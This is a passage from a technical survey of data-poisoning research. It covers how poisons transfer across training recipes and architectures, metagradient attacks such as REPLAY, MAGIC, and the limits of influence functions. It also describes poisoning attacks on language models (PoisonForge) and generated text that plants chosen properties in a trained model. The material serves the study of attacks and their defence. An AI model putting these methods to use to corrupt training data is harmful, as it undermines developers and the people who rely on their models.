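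*PoisonForge* reports the largest effect of a training recipe. Across three models, the attack's average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of additional ones, and 4.7% with fine-tuning of all the weights. Sun and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning dilutes the poison by spreading the updates over many more weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, which could account for some of the gap. Computing the loss on the instructions as well as the responses lowered the attack's success rate with LoRA from 38.6% to 17.7%.

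These poisons had not been fitted to any recipe, so overfitting by the attacker cannot explain the drops in their success. Models trained with some recipes learn less from a few unusual examples, which would weaken a poison even if the attacker had computed its gradient perfectly. When a poison has been fitted to one recipe and does worse on another, the cause could therefore be overfitting or the new recipe's lower sensitivity to unusual examples. To tell which, an experimenter would have to compute a new poison for the new recipe and see whether it does better than the old one.

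### New architectures

The same ambiguity affects tests on new architectures. Schwarzschild and colleagues computed feature collision poison on a variant of AlexNet, an older image network. It succeeded in 92% of trials on that network and 4% on ResNet-18. The success rate was also 4% in a separate test where the attacker knew the victim was a ResNet-18, so ResNet-18 resists this attack whether or not the attacker knows the architecture. That knowledge did matter for a backdoor attack in the same study, which succeeded in 18% of trials when the attacker knew the victim was a ResNet-18 and 2% when they did not.

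Gradient matching carries over to some architectures much better than to others. Geiping and colleagues computed poisons on ResNet-18, with changes of at most 8 levels, then trained three kinds of victim from scratch. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Models used to compute the poison | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45 | 36 | 8 |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55 | 37 | 7 |
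| Two of each architecture | 49 | 38 | 35 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues report 25% instead of 36% for MobileNetV2 with a single ResNet-18, and the same figures for the other two.

Adding more networks of the same architecture to the ensemble raised success on ResNet-18 but not on VGG11. Including VGG11 in the ensemble raised success on VGG11 from 8% to 35%, with little or no loss on the other architectures. One set of altered images can therefore work on three architectures at once. However, the mixed ensemble contained all three, so the test does not show how well its poison would work on a fourth.

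Geiping and colleagues tested one victim whose architecture they did not know. They uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models on customers' data, and used it to train a model five times. The attacker's label was the model's top prediction for the target in one run and among its top five predictions in all five. For this test they let pixel values change by up to 32 levels, four times the limit in some of their other ImageNet attacks.

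Poisons transfer poorly between architectures in the benchmark partly because its limit of 8 levels on pixel changes makes them weak to begin with. When He and colleagues allowed 16 levels, ordinary gradient matching succeeded on 42.9% of VGG11 victims.

Poison crafted without gradients can also work on many models. All 12 language models in *PoisonForge*, from five families, were vulnerable to some version of the attack, with peak success rates from 57.1% to 91.5% depending on the model. The poisoned examples taught a simple association between a task and some content, which any capable model can learn.

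### Retraining after indiscriminate attacks

The evidence so far concerns attacks on chosen inputs. Schwarzschild and colleagues remark that fewer researchers have studied how to lower the overall accuracy of neural networks, and most existing tests use very large budgets.

He and colleagues tested their worst-case search on an attack that alters between half and all of the training images. The attacker alternates between training a network and changing each image so that the network fits it more easily. The changes form patterns that reveal the labels, and the victim's network learns these patterns instead of the objects. When every image was altered by at most 8 levels, the attack without the search reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 21.2%. Adding the search reduced it to 10.9%, about the same as random guessing.

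Much of this damage remained when the optimizer, data augmentation or architecture changed. Without the search, accuracy was 19.7% with Adam, 40.8% with Mixup, 35.3% on VGG11 and 40.6% on the vision transformer. The search lowered accuracy in every case, but by only about 4 points for Mixup and the transformer. He and colleagues repeated their main experiments five times, with standard errors of at most about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10.

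The victim in these tests had no clean images to learn from. When half of the images were left clean, accuracy was 93.4% without the search and 90.0% with it, so altering the other half lowered accuracy by at most 4.8 points. TGDA lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points with a budget of only 3%, though without a pixel limit. Success with fully altered datasets is therefore weak evidence of how a small amount of poison behaves when the victim retrains.

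For small poisoning budgets, the best evidence is still the 2022 work by Lu and colleagues, which reported damage to victims trained from scratch, some of them with a different architecture from the attacker's. The claim by He and colleagues that those poisons hardly keep their effect after retraining is therefore too strong.

None of these studies takes one indiscriminate poison with a budget of a few percent and changes the victim's optimizer, augmentation and training length one at a time. Such an experiment would not need many training runs. If a new training recipe removed half of a 5.54-point drop, a handful of runs per condition would be enough to detect the difference.

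## Following the whole training run, 2024 and 2025

In every attack so far, the attacker finished the poison before the victim began training, and so could not know what weights the network would have when it trained on the poisoned images. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) let the attacker watch the weights and make new poison at every step. With 1% poison, the attack reduced networks to the accuracy of random guessing. In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues returned to poison fixed in advance, but computed its gradient exactly through the whole training run.

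### Poison made during training

The 2024 attack comes from research on distributed learning, in which many participants compute gradients on their own data and a central program averages them. A malicious participant can send any vector instead of a true gradient, even one that no data would produce, and researchers have known since 2017 that this can ruin a model. Bouaziz and colleagues asked whether a participant who can send only images could do the same damage.

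The attacker in this experiment sees the current weights at every training step and knows the update rule and how the victim combines gradients. The attacker does not see the clean batch, but estimates its gradient from a separate sample of similar images. The attacker then chooses a harmful gradient and adjusts the pixels of the poisoned images until they produce a gradient close to it. This technique, *gradient inversion*, was first used to reconstruct private training images from shared gradients. Reconstruction always has a solution because real images produced the gradient, but there may be no images that produce the gradient a poisoner chooses. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, while the network in this experiment had 1.6 million parameters.

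The harmful gradient also has to be large. If $g$ is the average clean gradient and $p$ the average poisoned one, a batch with 1% poison has the gradient $0.99\,g + 0.01\,p$. To reverse the victim's step, $p$ must point in the opposite direction to $g$ and be more than 99 times as long.

With 1% of the data poisoned, images made to reverse the gradient slowed training only slightly. A different target gradient worked much better. It was the average clean gradient with each entry shifted by a multiple of its standard deviation across images, which other researchers had designed to get past defences that discard unusual gradients. With this target and plain stochastic gradient descent, three of four runs diverged, even though every poisoned image had valid pixel values.

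The attack failed against the Adam optimizer, which rescales gradients and so limits the size of each step. The best validation accuracy was 67.1% without poison, 66.3% with 1% poison and 62.1% with 20%, although training with poison took longer to reach its best accuracy. An attacker who sent gradients instead of images reduced the same Adam-trained network's accuracy to about 10% at a 1% share, so the restriction to images protected this network almost completely. The attack also needed more poison against a vision transformer, and it weakened when the images had to stay close to real ones.

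Someone who posts images on the web works under very different conditions. Here the attacker computes each poisoned image for the exact weights the model has when it trains on that image, whereas an image fixed in advance is used with thousands of different sets of weights. The budget is also larger than it sounds, because supplying new images for 1% of every batch over 50 epochs takes about half as many different images as the training set contains. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker communicates with the model much more than a poisoner usually can. Their result shows that valid images can wreck a nonconvex network, but not that an attacker can choose such images in advance.

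Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, used gradient inversion to make poison before training starts. The attack targets ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. A unit that outputs zero for every training image receives no gradient and stops learning. The attacker first damages a private copy of the network to push many units towards this state, then constructs images whose gradients match a reference gradient computed for one digit in the damaged copy. The victim's network starts from different weights, and its training data is shuffled.

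Adding 200 such images, all with the same label, to the 60,000 in MNIST lowered accuracy after five epochs from about 96% to between 86% and 88% in most conditions. The loss is nearly 30 times the poisoning budget, but the evidence for it is weak. Li and colleagues ran each condition once, on a small fully connected network, and compared it with clean training but not with training on 200 added random or mislabelled images. Some networks recovered within the five epochs. When the attacker added 2,000 images covering all ten labels, the damage had almost disappeared after five epochs, so longer training might also undo it in the other conditions.

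### REPLAY

Engstrom and colleagues give the attacker no access during training. They compute a *metagradient*, the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training. If the choice is the poisoned data and the output is the validation loss, the metagradient is the poison gradient for one complete training run.

Like other forms of unrolling, the calculation needs the state of training at every step, including the weights and any running averages that the optimizer keeps. Maclaurin and colleagues recovered these states by running the updates in reverse. Engstrom and colleagues instead store a few states and recompute the others by rerunning training from the nearest earlier stored one. Their algorithm, REPLAY, relies on the second pass matching the first exactly, so they fix the data order, the augmentation and every other random choice.

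Suppose training takes 1,024 steps and the program divides it into 32 segments of 32 steps.

1. The program trains the network and stores only the state at the start of each segment.
2. It returns to the start of the last segment, reruns those 32 steps, and this time stores every state.
3. It differentiates back through the segment, deletes the 32 states, and moves to the segment before.

The program never holds more than about 64 states, 32 for the starts of segments and 32 within the current segment. Rerunning all the segments adds up to one extra training run. The paper counts three runs because it treats the original training and the pass that stores the segment starts as separate.

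For longer runs, the program can divide each segment again in the same way. With $k$ divisions at each level and $T$ training steps, REPLAY stores about $k \log_k T$ states and performs $1 + \log_k T$ training runs. For 1,024 steps, this gives the following trade-off.

| Method | Stored states | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 1,024 | 1 |
| REPLAY, $k = 32$ | 64 | 3 |
| REPLAY, $k = 4$ | 20 | 6 |
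| REPLAY, $k = 2$ | 20 | 11 |

For a network with ten million parameters, the weights alone would take about 41 gigabytes if the program stored every state, and 2.6 gigabytes with $k = 32$.

Differentiating through a training step takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass, because the step already contains a gradient, which must itself be differentiated. Even so, Engstrom and colleagues used the method on models with up to two billion parameters. The method differentiates through every training step, so it avoids the bias that comes from differentiating through only the last few.

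The memory obstacle that had held back unrolling since 2015 was a limitation of the tools. Storing some states and recomputing the rest, an old technique in computing, was enough to remove it.

### Exact gradients that do not help

REPLAY alone did not produce a working attack. On standard training routines, the exact metagradients were often infinite, as the long matrix products in unrolled derivatives would suggest, and they generally did not help with optimization. Engstrom and colleagues trace the problem to how the trained model depends on its data. If a tiny change in the data can lead training to a quite different model, the gradient at one dataset gives almost no information about nearby datasets.

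Optimization theory has a measure for this. A function $f$ is $\beta$-smooth at a point $z$ if

$$\lVert \nabla f(z) - \nabla f(z') \rVert \le \beta\, \lVert z - z' \rVert \quad \text{for all } z'$$

so that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of distance. A step of gradient descent with step size $1/\beta$ is then certain to lower $f$ by at least $\lVert \nabla f(z) \rVert^2 / 2\beta$. If $\beta$ is enormous, the guaranteed progress is negligible.

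Nobody can check this condition for every possible dataset, so Engstrom and colleagues devised a test that needs only three training runs. They call the property it measures *metasmoothness*. They pick a random change $v$ to the pixels of 1,000 training images and a small number $h$. The first run uses the original images, the second adds $hv$ to them, and the third adds $2hv$. Everything else stays the same. Let $\theta_0$, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the final value of one weight in the three runs. The score is

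$$\frac{\sum |\theta_2 - \theta_0|\; \operatorname{sign}(\theta_1 - \theta_0)\, \operatorname{sign}(\theta_2 - \theta_1)}{\sum |\theta_2 - \theta_0|}$$

with both sums over all the weights. A weight counts in favour if the second change to the data moved it in the same direction as the first, and against if it turned back. Weights that moved further overall count for more.

Suppose a model has two weights. Across the three runs, one ends at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and the other at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The score is $(0.4 - 0.1)/0.5 = 0.6$. It would be 1 if every weight kept moving in the same direction, and about 0 if the three runs ended at unrelated weights. The test does not use metagradients, so a low score cannot be due to an error in computing them.

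Engstrom and colleagues scored many versions of ResNet-9, a small nine-layer network, on CIFAR-10. Standard versions scored poorly. Several changes helped:

- They made the layers wider.
- They moved batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread within the batch, so that it came before the nonlinear function instead of after it.
- They scaled down the network's final outputs.
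- For the poisoning attack, they also replaced max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so a slight change to an image can switch which one it passes on. An average changes gradually.

Batch size mattered too. The smoothest versions were almost as accurate as the best ones.

They then used metagradients to raise the validation loss of networks with different smoothness scores, and the attack made much more progress on the smoother ones. This is some of the clearest evidence on the cause of the earlier failures, because REPLAY computed the exact gradient in every case and all the networks had nonconvex losses. The networks differed in how steadily training responded to changes in the data. A few changes to the network removed much of the erratic response while leaving the loss nonconvex, so nonconvexity permits such a response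 but does not make it inevitable.

The score is still a rough guide. It starts from the clean data and uses one random direction, while an attacker moves the data a long way in a direction chosen for its effect.

### The attack on CIFAR-10

For the poisoning attack, Engstrom and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training images, 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. The attacker controls 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5%, and starts with them unaltered. In each round, the attacker trains a network on the current data, computes the metagradient of the loss on a random batch of validation images, and updates the poison:

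$$z \leftarrow \Pi\big(z + \eta\, \operatorname{sign}(\text{metagradient})\big)$$

Here $z$ contains the pixels and labels of the poisoned images, and $\eta$ is the step size. The function $\Pi$ moves any out-of-range pixel value to the nearest permitted value and keeps each label a valid set of probabilities over the ten classes. The attacker can otherwise change the images as much as they like.

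Each round starts from new random weights and a new data order, so only changes that help across many seeds can build up. This serves the same purpose as MetaPoison's 24 networks, but each gradient covers a whole training run instead of two steps.

Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, a drop of 14 points, which is more than five times the poisoning budget. Each round's accuracy is measured on a newly trained network that has not yet contributed to the poison, so the damage does not depend on the victim using a seed the attacker has already seen. A single-layer network reaches 83% on clean CIFAR-10, so the poisoned deep network did worse than a much simpler model trained on clean data.

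The attacker computed this poison on a network adapted for smoothness, but a victim would have no reason to adapt theirs. Engstrom and colleagues therefore put the same 1,000 poisoned images into the training set of a corresponding standard network. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, about 70% of the drop in the adapted network.

The standard network was vulnerable to this poison, even though an attacker could not have found it using that network's own gradients. At least some of the apparent robustness of ordinary networks must therefore come from the difficulty of computing the poison. The attacker also does not need to control the victim's training, as long as they can find a smooth network similar enough to the victim's.

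### Canceling the gradient at a bad model

The previous best indiscriminate attack does not differentiate through training. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) take a network trained on clean data and alter its weights directly until it performs badly, while limiting how far the weights move. They then look for poisoned images that would make the victim's training stop at those weights.

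Training can stop only where the slope is zero. Let $g_c$ be the average gradient of the clean images at the bad weights, $g_p$ the average gradient of the poisoned images there, and $\varepsilon$ the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean ones. The attack, called *gradient canceling*, adjusts the poisoned images to minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert g_c + \varepsilon\, g_p \rVert^2$$

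The bad weights stay fixed, so the attacker needs neither an inverse Hessian nor a simulated training run. A zero gradient at those weights does not guarantee that a nonconvex network will reach them from a new starting point, so Lu and colleagues measured the damage by retraining from scratch.

With 3% poison, the attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.73 points, compared with 5.54 for TGDA, an earlier attack by Lu and colleagues. On MNIST, it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 9.55 points, compared with 1.11 for TGDA. They conclude that earlier attackers had not optimized their poison well enough.

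They also show that a small poisoning budget can put some target weights out of reach. For logistic regression with two classes, a poisoned point can contribute no less than about $-0.278$ to the gradient in the direction of the target weights, however extreme the point is. If the clean data contribute 0.1 in that direction, the attacker needs $\varepsilon \ge 0.1/0.278$, or about 36 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones. With less poison, no algorithm can produce exactly those weights. Logistic regression is convex, so nonconvexity does not cause this limit. Least-squares regression has no such limit, because a single point can have an arbitrarily large gradient in any direction.

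A similar threshold applies to the last layer of a network, although exceeding it does not guarantee success. For the ResNet-18 target, the estimated threshold was 129% poison. An attacker can still do much of the damage without reaching the target. The target model was 21.69 points less accurate than the clean one, and the attack lowered accuracy by 13.73 points with only 3% poison.

Most of these results allowed pixel values outside the range that ordinary image files can contain. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned MNIST images to the range of the clean data, the convolutional network's accuracy loss fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points.

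Engstrom and colleagues ran gradient canceling on CIFAR-10 with valid images only, and it lowered accuracy by less than one point, compared with the published figure of 13.73. They attribute the difference to this restriction. Their own attack lowered accuracy by 14 points, so their claim to have improved on the best earlier attack by an order of magnitude depends on the restriction.

The comparison also favours the newer metagradient attack because it changes labels as well as pixels, while gradient canceling, as published, changes only pixels. The two papers also use slightly different networks and budgets. On MNIST, clipping left more than half of the convolutional network's loss in place, so it is surprising that clipping removes almost all of the loss on CIFAR-10. A second group could measure the gap between the attacks by running both under the same rules.

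### How far the result reaches

Engstrom and colleagues tested the attack on one dataset and one small network. They describe the training routine as 12 epochs long, but their list of settings gives 18. Both are short, and targeted poisons can weaken when the victim trains for longer. The standard network in the transfer test was closely related to the attacker's, and they did not try the poison on a different family of network, such as a vision transformer.

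It is unclear how much the labels contributed. Random label flips barely harm networks at this budget, so wrong labels alone cannot explain the damage, but carefully chosen labels may make the altered images far more harmful. The attack can also split an image's label between several classes. A victim who accepts only one class per image would have to round these labels, which might weaken the poison. Testing an attack that optimized only the pixels would settle both questions.

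The attacker also knows the clean data and the training algorithm, apart from the smoothness changes. Both assumptions are standard in this research, but they matter more when the gradient describes the exact path of a training run.

Each round of the attack takes several times as much computation as training a network once. For a similar ResNet-9, computing one metagradient takes about 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, so 100 rounds would take about a day. The back-gradient attack took far longer, 2,153 hours, on a small MNIST network, but the newer attack would still be impractical for a model that takes weeks to train. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that attackers of large models could compute the metagradient on a smaller substitute model.

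### Predicting the effect of removing data

Influence functions had often failed the retraining test on deep networks, but it was unclear whether the fault lay with the first-order estimate, with the inverse Hessian, or with random variation between runs. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, used REPLAY to remove the last two. They give every training example a weight, which is normally 1, and compute the metagradient of a test image's loss with respect to all these weights. If $w$ is the list of weights and $f(w)$ the resulting loss, the prediction for a changed dataset is

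$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \nabla f(\mathbf{1})^{\top}(w - \mathbf{1})$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the list with every weight equal to 1. Removing an example means setting its weight to 0, so the predicted change is minus the sum of the gradient entries for the removed examples. This is an influence function in the original sense, but its derivative follows the actual training run and does not assume that training reached a minimum.

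The seed stays the same when the network trains again. Ilyas and Engstrom explain the reason by splitting the average squared error of any prediction into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f)$$

Here $\hat f$ is the prediction and the average is over seeds. A better method can reduce only the first part. The second part is the variation between runs, which no method can predict from the data, though it is zero when the seed is fixed.

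Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data many times, retraining, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's rank correlation was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned with LoRA, it was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the true losses in absolute size, whereas the other methods' predictions were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same graph.

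A first-order estimate can therefore be very accurate on a nonconvex network when 500 training images are removed, if the derivative is exact and the training is smooth. This does not mean that errors in the inverse Hessian caused every earlier failure. The existing methods aim to predict the average over seeds, so in a test with one fixed seed, the random variation of that run adds to their measured error.

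MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as more data were removed, visibly so at 20%. Removing images at random also changes the model less than an attacker would want, because the effects of the removals tend to cancel. A poisoner chooses changes that all push the model in the same direction, which can take it beyond the range where a linear estimate works.

When the victim's seed is unknown, Ilyas and Engstrom recommend averaging predictions from many seeds. Each seed requires another metagradient, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The compute also grows with the number of test images whose losses the user wants to predict separately. An indiscriminate attacker doesn't need a separate metagradient for each image, because one can cover the average loss over many images.

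MAGIC needs smooth training as much as the attack does. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training before the calculation begins can be enough to make training smooth. The early part of training therefore seems to cause much of the erratic behaviour, at least in their experiments. However, the resulting gradient leaves out any effect the data had during those first steps.

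### Metagradients in 2026

Numerical overflow is still a problem. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which tests MAGIC on models as they acquire new capabilities, notes that the running derivative can overflow during a full run because the algorithm never rescales it. Rescaling the derivative at each step would prevent infinite values, but it would not make the gradient of an erratic training run more useful.

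Other researchers have begun to use these gradients. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to estimate how each training demonstration affects a robot's performance. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the influence of every training example on many test queries at once, which would address MAGIC's main drawback.

The extension closest to poisoning is *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026), which deals with text. An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel, so the poison gradient does not apply directly. The paper instead computes metagradients for the weights of whole training examples and uses them as a reward to train a language model that writes the examples. In one experiment, the generator rephrased Wikipedia articles so that training a second model on them encoded a QR code in the weights of that model's output layer.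 Differentiating through several training steps instead of one helped for this and two other targets. The experiments steer a model towards a chosen property and are not designed to lower its overall accuracy, so it remains open whether metagradients could produce an indiscriminate attack on text.

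## What influence scores measure and how well they select poisons, 2022 to 2026

MAGIC predicted the effect of removing data accurately because it followed one training run exactly and kept the same random seed. Influence functions take much less computation, but on deep networks their estimates had often disagreed with the results of retraining. From 2022, researchers asked whether those estimates accurately measured something else, and whether that quantity would help someone poison a training run they will never see.

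### A model held close to the old one

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

- The *warm-start gap* arises because the formula describes training that continues from the existing weights, while retraining starts again from the beginning.
- The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which penalizes any move away from the existing weights.
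- The *non-convergence gap* arises because the formula assumes that training has finished, and it usually hasn't.
- *Linearization error* comes from extending a slope in a straight line.
- *Solver error* comes from approximating the inverse Hessian.

Linearization and solver error are the only calculation errors. The three gaps would remain even if the calculation were exact, because the formula and the retraining test concern different models.

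Bae and colleagues also worked out which model the formula does describe. Let $w_0$ be the existing weights, trained on $n$ examples. When a developer removes example $z$, the influence function approximates the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(w, w_0)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z, w)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2$$

The term $D_i$ penalizes any change from the old model's prediction on training example $i$. For squared error, it is half the squared change. The middle term pushes the model to forget $z$ by fitting it worse, and the last term, with damping constant $\lambda$, keeps the weights near $w_0$. The solution is called the *proximal Bregman response function*.

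Suppose a model is a single number $w$, fitted to 100 numbers with a mean of 10. Training stops early, at $w = 8$, and the developer removes one of the numbers, which equals 0. The influence function predicts that $w$ will rise by 0.08. Without damping, the objective above gives a rise of 0.081. If the developer continues training on the other 99 numbers, $w$ rises by 2.1, to 10.1. Of that rise, 2 comes from finishing the training and 0.1 from removing the number. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) interprets influence functions the same way for language models.

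### The measured gaps

To measure the five parts, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. For each removal, they trained a series of models, adding the formula's assumptions one by one, and measured how far the outputs on the training data moved at each step. The table gives some of the average distances. Output scales differ between models, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

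| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
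| Small transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In the image networks, the calculation errors are tiny beside the gaps. In the transformer they make up about 5% of the total.

The second table shows rank correlations between influence estimates and actual changes in test loss on MNIST for three ways of training without the removed example.

| Network | From the original start | From the trained weights | Held close to the old model |
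|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so none of the figures in the first column differs clearly from zero.

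Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and they dispute Basu and colleagues' claim that the functions are fragile. They add that these estimates could replace retraining for many purposes, including poisoning. That may hold if the victim briefly fine-tunes a model that the attacker also has. But if the victim trains from new random weights, a better approximation of the inverse Hessian will not help the attacker, because most of the disagreement with retraining comes from the gaps. The disagreement is probably larger than in the tables when the attacker doesn't know the victim's seed, because the retraining from the start reused the original initial weights and, for most of the run, the original order of the data.

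The linearization error is small only when one example out of thousands is removed. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the data, this error rose sharply and the warm-start gap grew.

### How long a prediction lasts

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions behind influence functions and found that four, including convexity, can be repaired or avoided. As with the loss that had two separate basins, if the Hessian is invertible at the trained weights, the formula describes how the nearby solution moves, although a new training run may end elsewhere.

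They also remove the need for an invertible Hessian by ignoring directions with little curvature. Damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, would not have been enough alone for their ResNet. A reasonable constant was around 0.0001, while the most negative curvature was about −5.

The assumption they could not repair is that a small change to the data leads to a proportionally small change in the weights. Suppose the developer gives some examples extra weight $\epsilon$ and trains for $T$ steps. Let $S$ be the sum of the learning rates over those steps. The distance between the changed and unchanged runs is at most

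$$C\,\epsilon\, S\,\big(1 + e^{2AS}\big)$$

where $C$ reflects how strongly the reweighting alters the gradient and $A$ how quickly the loss and its gradient can change as the weights move. An upper limit like this can be far too pessimistic, so Schioppa and colleagues measured the distance. They took partly trained models, gave 16 examples extra weight, and kept the data order and all other random choices fixed. The distance did grow roughly exponentially with $S$. For BERT, the fitted growth rate ranged from 30 to 130. At a rate of 30, the distance grows about 20-fold each time $S$ increases by 0.1.

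Predictions got worse as the runs diverged. In another test, they slightly reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn, continued training, and compared the changes in loss on 16 test examples with influence scores computed at the start. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and stayed near zero. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the correlation was never as high and declined steadily.

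Schioppa and colleagues infer that influence functions can predict only a limited number of further training steps and should not be tested against retraining from scratch. MAGIC's later results narrow this conclusion. Its predictions held over a whole run because it recomputed the derivative at every step and used a training routine that responded smoothly to the data, whereas the scores in the fading experiment came from a single set of weights. An attacker who scores poisons on one trained network is using the kind of scores that Schioppa and colleagues tested. These may help against a victim who briefly fine-tunes the same network, but there is little reason to trust them over a long run.

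### Predicting a range of outcomes

These tests all compare a prediction with one retrained model. But retraining on the same data with different random seeds produces a range of models, and *Distributional Training Data Attribution* argues that attribution methods should predict how a change in the data alters that whole range.

The paper also explains why influence functions can work at all on nonconvex losses. During training, one can track how much the weights would shift if example $z$ counted for slightly less. Call this response $r$. Averaged over batches, each step with learning rate $\eta$ updates it by

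$$r \leftarrow (I - \eta H)\,r + \eta\,\nabla \ell(z, w)$$

This is unrolling, with the derivative carried forward. For one parameter with curvature $H = 2$, gradient $\nabla \ell = 1$ and learning rate 0.1, the response $r$ starts at 0, moves to 0.1, then 0.18, and settles at 0.5. It stops changing when $Hr = \nabla \ell$, and the influence function is the smallest solution of that equation. Long unrolling and the influence formula therefore agree, even without convexity.

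The proof requires a learning rate that shrinks towards zero at a suitable pace. It also requires that training end at a local minimum, because the response grows without limit at a saddle point, and that the example's gradient have no component in the flat directions of the loss. Even then, unrolling and influence functions agree only up to a shift along those flat directions, and this shift depends on the history of the run. In a test on predicting concrete strength, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions hardly affected the outputs of interest.

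That is more reassuring for someone who reweights examples than for a poisoner who alters them. The paper shows that reweighting produces no shift along the flat directions in linear models. Altering an input can produce such a shift even in a linear model. In the two-weight example, the attacker moved a training point, and a shift along the valley accounted for the difference between the true rate of 0 and the predicted rate of −0.25.

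If the victim's seed $s$ is unknown, the natural goal is to choose the poison that does most damage on average:

$$\max_{D_p}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[L(D_{val}, w_s)\big]$$

where $w_s$ are the weights that training with seed $s$ produces. The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients from separate runs, which is in effect what Engstrom and colleagues followed by using a new seed in every round. But an average can hide a lot. In a small regression task from the distributional paper, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A ranking by average effect would miss the neighbour.

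*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which the difference would affect a decision. Removing one suspect example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten, so their average effects are equal. An attacker could face the same choice between two poisons. If the victim trains once, the first poison is certain to do slight damage, while the second has a one-in-ten chance of doing ten times as much. A victim who trains ten models and keeps the best one would almost always escape the second poison but not the first.

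A small change in training order can greatly change an influence score. In one experiment, two training runs of a small network on part of MNIST differed only in the order of the first two images of the digit 1. The same image got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Across seeds, influence functions and two faster alternatives, TracIn and TRAK, often differed on which examples mattered most. TracIn adds up the similarity between training and test gradients at several points in the run, while TRAK compares compressed gradients.

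A shift of this kind may be real, because an image may matter more when the network sees it early. Both scores are then right about their own runs, but neither is much use to a poisoner who doesn't know the victim's data order. Panda and colleagues propose a score based on how easily an observer could tell whether training had included the example, given the normal variation in training. They estimate it from gradient similarities within one run, and it was much more consistent across seeds. A consistent score can still be wrong in the same way every time, but they did show that theirs can identify poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data of an eight-billion-parameter language model, which is useful to defenders.

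### Effects that do not add up

A poisoner needs a set of examples, and influence functions estimate the effect of a set by adding up the effects of its members. This estimate can be wrong even for a convex learner as simple as the mean. Suppose ten clean numbers have a mean of 0 and the attacker adds copies of the number 11. The influence function predicts that each copy will raise the mean by 1.1. In fact, each copy raises it by less than the one before, so the mean is 1 after one copy, 1.83 after two, and 5.5 after ten, instead of the predicted 11.

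Removal works the other way. With both copies in the data, removing one lowers the mean by 0.83, because the other remains. Removing both lowers it by 1.83, which is 2.2 times as much. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the general rule for linear regression. If the data contain $c$ identical copies of a point, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1 - c\,h}$$

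Here $h$ is the point's *leverage*, the rate at which the fitted value at that point changes with the point's own label. For the mean of 12 numbers, $h = 1/12$ and the ratio is 2.2. For two copies with a leverage of 0.45, the ratio is 11. An example can therefore look harmless on its own but have a large effect together with its duplicate.

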